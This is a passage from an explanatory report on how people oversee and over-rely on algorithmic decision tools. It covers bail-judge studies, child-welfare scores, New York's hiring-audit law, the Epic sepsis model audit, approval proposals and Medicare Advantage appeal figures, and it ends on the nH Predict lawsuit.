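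The difference seems to come from how the judges used facts that the software left out. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Besides the scores, the report gave details such as the defendant's address and telephone number, and sometimes a court officer's warning that the person might harm someone. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts predicted little. They gave less weight to the officer's warnings, which did predict misconduct.

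The weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money for release, although the report did not show what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often imposed conditions such as supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

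Events in other cases also affected the weaker judges. After a hearing for somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, but the better judges' rate hardly changed.

These comparisons are rougher than the 90 per cent figure, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. The researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the software was below 90 per cent, so the group may well include judges who are probably worse than the software. Results from the first half of a judge's cases predicted her results in the second half, which suggests that the differences between judges are not just luck. But the average judge had about 600 cases, which was generally too few to assess one person reliably.

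### Showing the advice in only some cases

The city's records do not show what its judges would have decided without seeing the scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, addressed this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether an arrested person must deposit money before release (cash bail) or can go free without paying. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history, leads to a recommendation for one or the other. The judge saw the assessment in a random selection of hearings, but the researchers knew its recommendation in all of them.

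In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the number of hearings for each combination of recommendation and decision, from which these shares follow:

| | Advice hidden (943 hearings) | Advice shown (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge followed or matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
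| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but barely changed how often the judge set cash bail. The advice seems to have affected which people were given cash bail more than it affected how many were.

To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. The judge could release somebody without bail who then missed court or committed a crime, or demand cash bail from somebody who would have done neither without it. No record can directly show what somebody would have done without cash bail. But because chance decided in which cases the judge saw the advice, the cases with and without advice should have about the same share of people who would have neither missed court nor committed a crime.

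Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge releases 750 of them without bail. When the judge doesn't see the advice, 600 of the 750 cause no trouble and 150 do. When the judge sees it, 620 cause no trouble and 130 do. The advice has prevented 20 bad releases. It has also prevented 20 unnecessary bail demands, because both groups had the same number of harmless people and 20 more of them went free. The researchers can therefore calculate how much the advice changed the number of mistakes without knowing the total number of mistakes. This works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

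In the real trial, the advice made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge did with or without its advice. It made significantly more mistakes in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and in particular, following it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. A large language model would also have made worse decisions than the judge.

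No defendant in the trial received a decision from the tool alone, but the researchers could still assess it, as a simplified version of their argument shows. When the advice was hidden, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so their behaviour is on record. In 89 cases, the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended release, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved without cash bail. If more than 142 of the 195 caused no trouble, the tool would have made more mistakes than the judge, even if none of the 89 would have caused any.

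These error rates count an unnecessary bail demand as equal to a release that ends in a crime. The method allows other weights, and someone who cares much more about preventing violence might rate a strict tool more favourably. The data come from an interim stage of the trial, with about 1,900 hearings in one county, so the advice may have had an effect too small for the researchers to detect.

### Withholding advice as a routine check

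An office could permanently hide the advice in a small random share of its cases. Suppose caseworkers close 60 per cent of low-scoring files when they see the score, but only 40 per cent when it is hidden. Seeing the score then leads them to close an additional one in five low-scoring files. If children later come to more harm when the score is shown than when it is hidden, the caseworkers are relying on it too much.

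Withholding advice, unlike planting errors, could reveal a fault that nobody knows about. If software starts losing records, as Allegheny County's did, caseworkers who trust the score too much will miss more of the wrongly scored families when they see it than when they don't. Alert caseworkers will protect these families about as well either way. Withholding advice also takes less time than recording a first judgement, because the caseworker decides each case only once.

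Hiding the advice in some cases to measure its effect requires many cases. The Dane County study split about 1,900 hearings evenly between those with and without the advice, and estimated the change in agreement with a standard error of 2 percentage points. An office that hid the advice in one case in ten would need about 5,500 cases for the same precision. Measuring an effect on harm to children would require even more, because harm is much rarer than disagreement about a file. As with planted errors, the team's average could also mask one person who always defers to the advice.

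Caseworkers may take more care when the score is missing, as they may when their first judgements are recorded. This could make the score look worse than it is. The most serious objection is that some families would lose the benefit of a useful score, but withholding the score is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive rules for when to show advice, so an office could stop withholding the score in the kinds of cases where it has proved useful.

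### Following a recommendation without believing it

Even a comparison like this cannot show why people follow advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to investigate one reason other than trust. Kentucky's software scored defendants' risk from 0 to 24, and court officers told judges over the phone whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The software still calculated risk the same way, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

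If judges cared only about the information in the prediction, the recommendation should have changed nothing, because it told them nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that it changed the cost of a mistake. Suppose a judge demands money bail whenever the following is true:

probability of misconduct × blame for a bad release > cost of demanding bail

If a judge gives the blame for a release that goes wrong a weight of 10 and demanding bail a weight of 2, she demands bail from anyone with more than a 20 per cent risk. Once the legislature has recommended release, she can say that she followed the law's advice. If this reduces the weight of the blame to 6, her threshold rises to 33 per cent. She will then release a defendant with a 25 per cent risk, although her opinion of him and of the software has not changed.

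In about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the reform, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants with 13 points, just below the high-risk cut-off, with those who had 14. After the reform, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But they had already been 6.5 points more likely to avoid it before the reform, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". The difference of 6.2 points is the estimated effect of the recommendation. It is an increase of about 40 per cent relative to defendants with 14 points, 16 per cent of whom avoided money bail.

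The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had perhaps not done before. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. Releases also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low-risk without software.

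Albright did not measure blame, so the results could have other explanations. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The state's endorsement might also have increased their trust in the risk levels, though this is less likely to explain the results for people with no risk factors. The evidence that deference can come from something other than trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it comes from liability.

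In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation helped white defendants about twice as much as Black defendants. Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given these judges less protection from political criticism. If so, judges can defer more or less to the same advice depending on how much it protects them.

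A high override rate doesn't rule out this kind of deference. After the 15-point rise, judges granted release without money bail in only about 46 per cent of low- and moderate-risk cases, so they were still rejecting more than half of the recommendations. A manager who looked only at the override rate would probably conclude that judges were largely ignoring the recommendations.

### Why did overrides help in one place and hurt in another?

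The hotline and city court findings conflict partly because the researchers examined different kinds of overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at how call workers responded when the displayed score was wrong. But the workers also closed about 29 per cent of the calls for which the corrected score made an investigation mandatory, and some of those decisions may have been good and others bad. Angelova and colleagues assess all of a judge's decisions together, so many poor corrections could outweigh a few excellent ones. Call workers might look much less impressive if they were assessed the same way.

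The two bail studies also make different comparisons. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases and the judge set it in about 25 per cent. The tool's poor result may therefore come partly from where its designers drew the line between release and bail. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by comparing judges and software at the same release rate. A judge could outperform an overly strict recommendation and still rank people by risk less accurately than the software.

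Access to information the software lacked probably explains some of the remaining difference. Call workers had information from a conversation that was not available to the software, and records that contradicted its inputs. The city's judges had a short report, much of which the software had already used. But the best judges had the same report and still did better than the software, so reviewers also need to know which of the extra facts matter. Angelova and colleagues cite similarly mixed results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees, and most departures from a guideline on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

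Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends on the kind of error as well as its size. If a family has a long history in the records but its score was calculated as if it had none, a careful reviewer can notice the contradiction. But when a defendant with a low score commits a crime, there may have been nothing to notice, because even a good forecast is often wrong about individuals. The hotline results are therefore encouraging evidence that reviewers can catch a malfunction, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a system that is working as designed.

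Better feedback might help, but none of these studies tests it. The city's judges did not detectably improve with years of experience, as one would expect if they seldom learned how their decisions turned out. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling them which released defendants later missed court or were arrested. This feedback could teach judges which facts matter, but it would leave out the people they jailed unnecessarily. A judge who hears only about bad releases may just become stricter.

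Fear of blame could explain why so many judges did worse than the software only if it made them cautious about the wrong people or at the wrong times. The comparison already accounts for the lower release rate of a judge who is equally cautious with everyone. The drop in releases after a violent crime fits this description. Angelova and colleagues think that a vivid case makes the weaker judges overestimate the danger from other defendants, while Albright notes that such a case could also make judges more afraid of criticism. Where judges are elected, a researcher could check whether the drop is larger shortly before an election, when criticism would hurt them more.

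## Independent audits and approval before use

Researchers could learn about reliance from the hotline and court records only because they compared what people did with how good the software was. An independent auditor can make the same comparison, given access to the right material:

| Material | What it shows about the system | What it shows about its users |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals, contracts, training records | Intended uses and known limits | Whether staff may override, and what their employer has told them |
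| Code and training data | Where errors are likely | Almost nothing |
| Outputs on test cases | How often it is wrong, and for whom | Nothing, unless reviewers take part in the test |
| Outcomes of real cases | Its accuracy, where outcomes are visible | How good the final decisions were |
| Logs of reviewers' decisions | Little | How often and how quickly they agree with it |

To detect over-trust, an auditor has to measure both the system and its users. Suppose one auditor tests a child-welfare score on 1,000 old cases and finds it right in 900, while another reads the office's logs and finds that caseworkers override 5 per cent of the scores. These overall figures do not show that the score is right in only 60 of the 100 cases involving families who had recently moved to the county, compared with 840 of the other 900. If caseworkers override 5 per cent of the newcomers' scores too, they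 correct at most five of the 40 errors. They rely on the score equally for both groups, although it is wrong six times as often for newcomers. An auditor would need the accuracy and override rates for each group to find this. She would also have to check that the files showed which families had recently moved, because otherwise the caseworkers could not have known when to be careful.

### A hiring law that depends on reliance but doesn't measure it

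New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool must have an auditor test it every year for differences between sexes and between racial groups, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group selected

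If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a much lower ratio.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, point out that this describes the organisation rather than the software, so two employers with the same product can have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. A company whose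 written policy makes the score one factor among five may conclude that it is exempt, even if its recruiters interview whoever scores highest. This over-reliance would bring the tool under the law, but nobody is required to check for it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Some employers may not have used such a tool, may have decided that theirs was exempt, or may have posted the report where the investigators couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a poor ratio on a public website could invite a discrimination claim that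 costs far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day.

The published audits are weak evidence. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but auditors may pool data from many employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Another 16 per cent used test data, and some auditors had given imaginary applicants random scores.

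For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the company interviews the top 20, who are 15 men and five women. The audit would report a ratio of 1, which means equal rates, even though women were interviewed at only 0.33 times the rate of men.

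Missing data cause further uncertainty, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all *x* unknown applicants belonged to the group in question:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + *x*)

highest possible rate = (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

If the software selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, the reported ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. But if another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 (if all 20 were women and were rejected) to 1.08 (if all 20 were women and were selected). In the audits that gave enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to whichever group is being measured, which is extreme because they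 cannot all belong to every group at once. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones.

Even a flawless audit under Local Law 144 would not examine how recruiters use the software. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who mostly disregarded a biased system still chose more men because of it. An auditor following the law could have detected the system's bias but not how much it affected their choices. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future auditors examine tools as part of the whole hiring process, including the people who make the decisions.

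The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same ones and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, which measured the behaviour of hotline staff rather than recruiters, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

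The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It could learn more from these about how recruiters use a score than from a published table. The department may also have become a tougher regulator since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, among other subjects.

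### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor may see

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law requires the employer to arrange an audit, but the vendor usually built the model and holds much of what an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify how auditors gain access, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend broader access, for example through a remote connection that lets an auditor run any test on the system without seeing the vendor's secrets.

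Auditors checking for over-trust need the employer's logs, which record what reviewers did; better access to the software would help little. The employer can share these logs without exposing the vendor's secrets, but it may have its own reasons to refuse. For example, an auditor could learn from them that managers expect a caseworker to close 60 files a day. Staff may also fear that an auditor will report them for carelessness. Publishing results only for whole teams would reduce that fear, but it would also hide a person who accepts everything the system recommends.

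Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the product, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one, and Gerchick and colleagues warn that employers may go "opinion shopping". One auditor in their collection declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool, though it may have failed some in unpublished audits, since employers have little reason to publish bad results.

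A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the employer, which would stop employers from shopping around for an auditor. But besides independence, an auditor needs the time, skills and instructions to look properly. The city department does not depend on employers for its income, yet it found only one problem where the Comptroller found 17.

### Michigan researchers check a vendor's figures

Hospitals are sometimes well placed to test a vendor's claims because they hold both the system's scores and the patients' records. The best-known case involves a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, had provided the model to hundreds of hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

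The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of such pairs right. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63 per cent.

At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about 88 per cent of the alerts were false. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. The risk of sepsis among patients the model did not flag was 5.4 per cent, only slightly lower than the 6.6 per cent risk among all patients. A nurse who was reassured by the absence of an alert would therefore have trusted the model far too much.

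The news organisation STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, reduced the model's dependence on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, later examined the timing of the original model's predictions. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they used predictions from the entire hospital stay. This fell to 62 per cent when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from detecting that doctors were already worried. A doctor who orders tests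 and then sees the score rise could easily treat it as a second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own suspicion. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they counted the same X-ray twice.

These researchers showed how much trust the model deserved, but they did not measure how much doctors and nurses trusted it, so their results don't show whether hospitals over-relied on the alerts or had learned to ignore them.

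### Government audit offices

Public audit offices have legal powers to demand records and do not depend on fees from the agencies they examine. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch national government, examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. Its auditors worked from a list of questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. The ethical questions cover human autonomy, so an auditor can ask whether officials are able to step in. But officials may be able to step in and never do so, and this kind of question does not require the auditor to count the wrong outputs they accept.

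Recent audits in New York have examined how governments oversee and keep track of AI tools, a step that comes before checking how staff use them. The State Comptroller reviewed state agencies' use of AI between January 2019 and November 2024, including software used to monitor prisoners' phone calls and to detect fraudulent driving-licence applications. Government Technology reported that he found "insufficient central guidance and oversight". City & State (2026) reported on his later audit of New York City, which relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number. An auditor can't examine how staff use a tool that nobody has declared. But an agency could declare every tool and publish a policy for each without knowing whether its staff catch any errors.

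An audit office could use methods described earlier to check whether people trust a system too much. It could compare logs with outcomes, plant errors with the agency's consent, or ask the agency to withhold the system's advice in a random share of cases. These methods would take longer than reading policies, but an office with legal access to the records is better placed to use them than a consultant the agency hired.

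### Proving over-reliance to a court

Weak audits also affect people who go to court, because they leave little evidence of how staff used a system. Laux and Ruschemeier explain why automation bias would be hard to prove under the EU's AI Act. A case usually concerns too few decisions to reveal a tendency. A court could order an experiment that recreated the office's working conditions, but this would probably take too long and cost too much. There is no standard test for automation bias, and researchers dispute how well even the best-known test for unconscious prejudice predicts what people do.

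They conclude that, for now, a court would have to rely on psychologists who review the conditions in which officials worked. These psychologists could look at the training material and when officials made their decisions. For instance, if a caseworker closed 40 low-scoring cases in 20 minutes, she averaged 30 seconds per case, which may not be enough time to read the call notes. This would be good evidence that she was not checking the cases, but it would not show that any particular decision was wrong.

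The parties may also disagree about which decision would have been correct. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that promises to select minority applicants at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most-selected group. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer might reasonably think the process was fair. A court applying discrimination law might use neither standard.

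Courts may still have to decide how much people relied on a system. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself fall under the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions if a lender draws strongly on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. As with New York's hiring law, people's legal protection depends on how heavily staff rely on a score, and few organisations measure that reliance.

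### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Because over-reliance is hard to prove afterwards, lawmakers could require evidence before an agency starts using a system. Green (2022) proposes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after examining 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Officials accept bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training has reliably solved the problem.

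Governments often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Catching those mistakes can be harder than making the predictions.

Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence.

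The reviewer can also get the blame for the system's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but someone else had decided to give the police such an unreliable system.

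Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the software is dependable and that the decision is suitable for it. The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the system and that their decisions improve with it. Developers would first run quick, cheap tests with members of the public, and then developers and agencies would test the system with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use. Green models the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

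Some later evidence is more favorable to human reviewers. The judge in Dane County made better decisions than the tool, with or without its advice, and Green had already acknowledged the Allegheny hotline workers as an exception. These results count against the view that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but they support the demand for local evidence. If reviewers do well in one office and badly in another, an agency can't assume that its own staff will do well.

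The evidence would come from developers and agencies, who usually want the system approved. They could test errors that are easy to spot, choose their most careful staff as participants, or stop when the results look good. The evidence would be more credible if an independent auditor designed the test and published the plan before seeing any results. The test would still have the usual limits of a laboratory study.

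Cost is another obstacle. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but doubt that European lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system. For a small county, the test might cost more than the software. Several counties could share a test of the same product, but the results might not apply to a county that gives its caseworkers twice as many files as the others.

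Waiting for approval can also do harm, because Green's default leaves decisions to people, whose unaided judgement may be worse than the system's. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the software when they overrode it, which gives little reason to expect that they would do better without it. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can pursue other reforms instead of keeping its old methods. But a fair procedure would at least test the old method by the same standard, by measuring how many mistakes people make without the system.

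The hardest problem may be that an approval applies only to the system as it was when it was tested. Allegheny County's software lost parts of families' records without any change to the policy for its use, and Epic rebuilt its sepsis model after hospitals had adopted it. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether an employer's 2023 and 2024 audits covered the same version of a tool. The supplier of a language model may replace it several times a year, and each version may make different mistakes. Reviewers change too, as experienced staff leave and those who stay get used to the system.

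Green recognises part of this problem and asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm after they adopt it. A council could help enforce that monitoring by approving a system for only two years, on the condition that reviewers continue to catch a stated share of planted errors. The council would also have to decide which changes require a new test. Requiring one for every software update might lead the agency to stop installing useful corrections, but requiring one only for a change of product would let a supplier replace almost everything the council had approved.

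## Appeals by the people affected

A person who receives a wrong decision may notice the error the same day, while the next audit may be a year away. For example, a mother may know that a finding of neglect is based on another family's records, and a patient may know that he still can't climb the stairs to his flat.

### What an appeal needs

Suppose a child-welfare system gives a family a risk score of 19, a caseworker visits and records a finding of neglect, and the mother appeals. If nobody tells her about the score, she will dispute only what the caseworker saw. If the decision letter mentions the score but explains it only as "high risk", she has no specific claim to dispute. If it also cited two earlier reports from a school, she could reply that her children never went there. She also needs to see the reports, and she may need an adviser, particularly where the law presumes that a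 computer was working properly.

The official who hears the appeal should not start from the same score. The Greek teachers who began with a wrong grade left much of the error in place even though they had the answer key, and an appeal officer who sees the score of 19 first may do the same. She could read the file and write down a provisional decision before she sees the score or the caseworker's finding. This would take far less work than doing it for every case, because few cases reach an appeal.

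Even when an appeal meets all these conditions, the office may learn nothing from it. If the officer reverses the finding but nobody corrects the school records, the family will get another high score after the next phone call, and nobody will ask why the caseworker accepted the first one. An appeal can expose over-trust only if the people who run the system and supervise its users are told about the reversal and the reason for it.

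### Few people appeal, and most of them succeed

Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers require "prior authorisation" for many expensive services, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it. Some use software to help review the requests.

The latest overall figures come from reports that insurers send to the government, compiled by the health-policy organisation KFF in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials. The insurers, who hear the first appeal themselves, wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials appealed.

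Patients leaving hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy, did even better on appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests for admission. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials.

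UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, reversed 99.7 per cent. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate of 95 per cent largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42 per cent of the appeals. But the other insurers must together have reversed more than 90 per cent of theirs for the overall rate to be that high.

First appeals succeed far less often in traditional Medicare than in Medicare Advantage. The government runs traditional Medicare itself and requires prior authorisation for only a few services. KFF found that 28.7 per cent of first appeals there succeeded in 2022, including 63.9 per cent of those for medical equipment and 26.3 per cent of those for ambulance transport. These differences may reflect the services, the quality of the first decisions or the people who heard the appeals, and the totals can't separate these explanations. The Medicare Advantage figures also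 don't distinguish denials in which software played a part.

### Between 8 and 98 wrong denials in every 100

Suppose an insurer issues 100 denials, ten people appeal, and the insurer reverses eight of the ten. It is tempting to conclude that about 80 per cent of the denials were wrong. But if all 90 of the denials that nobody appealed were right, only eight of the 100 were wrong. If all 90 were wrong, the total is 98. In general:

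lowest possible share wrong = share appealed × share of appeals reversed

highest possible share wrong = lowest possible share + share not appealed

The distance between the two limits is the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both limits but does not narrow the range.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together the inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. With the overall figures for 2024, they give these ranges:

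| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Denials that may have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice that for long-term care hospitals, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely. On these figures alone, insurers' denials could have been wrong more often for the hospitals than for the nursing facilities.

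Estimating a single figure for the accuracy of all denials requires guessing how the people who did not appeal differ from those who did. Some probably accepted the denial because they had a weak case, which would make the unappealed denials more accurate than the appealed ones. But others had a strong case and nobody to help them. Patients with a persistent relative or a well-staffed hospital are more likely to appeal, and the hospital has its own reason to help, since a patient waiting to leave occupies a bed. For rehabilitation and long-term hospital care, a first denial delayed admission by five to six days on average. A frail person may well go home or pay for the care instead of waiting.

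The trend over time is weak evidence that insurers would also reverse many of the remaining denials if people appealed them. KFF reports that the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while insurers continued to reverse more than 80 per cent of those appealed. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the reversal rate. However, insurers may also have changed what they denied.

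A better method is to re-examine a random sample of denials, whether or not anybody appealed. The inspector general did this for denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The appeal figures for 2019 showed only that between about 6 and 99 per cent of denials were wrong. The sample suggests that the overturn rate was much higher than the share of all denials that were wrong, and that appeals corrected only about half of the wrong denials.

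That 13 per cent is an average across many services and may be out of date. For nursing facilities in 2024, reversed denials alone made up 17 per cent of all denials. Either insurers were worse at judging these requests than the average suggests, or they reversed some denials that an outside doctor would have upheld.

All of these calculations concern denials, since a patient has no reason to appeal an approval, even a wrong one.

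### What a reversal shows about the first reviewer

Insurers say many denials result from poor paperwork. If a doctor forgets to send the notes on a patient's wound and supplies them on appeal, the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision based on the records she had. According to Healthcare Dive, the inspector general's office acknowledged that its data could not show which denials were inappropriate.

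KFF suggests a more tactical explanation for the reversals in nursing cases. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to give in to the people who make them, whatever it thinks of their cases. A reversal rate of 99.7 per cent could reflect terrible first decisions, or just an insurer that hardly ever contests an appeal.

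To learn about over-trust, an insurer would have to record why each appeal succeeded and compare the reason with what the first reviewer could see:

| Why the appeal succeeded | What it suggests about the first reviewer |
|---|---|
| The doctor supplied a missing document | Little, unless the reviewer should have asked for it |
| The file already contradicted the software's output | The reviewer may have accepted the output without reading the file |
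| A second reviewer weighed the same evidence differently | Little in one case, but a pattern may reveal over-reliance |
| The insurer wanted to avoid an outside review | Nothing |

Only the second row is direct evidence of the mistake the caseworker may have made when she saw the low score and closed the case, but an overturn rate includes all four rows.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, mostly over coverage that ended while a patient was in a nursing facility. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, even though their insurer had promised that people would make those decisions.

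Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, recounts his family's case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. By that account, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that his medical records show the fractures, that somebody appealed on his behalf, and that the company did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegations.

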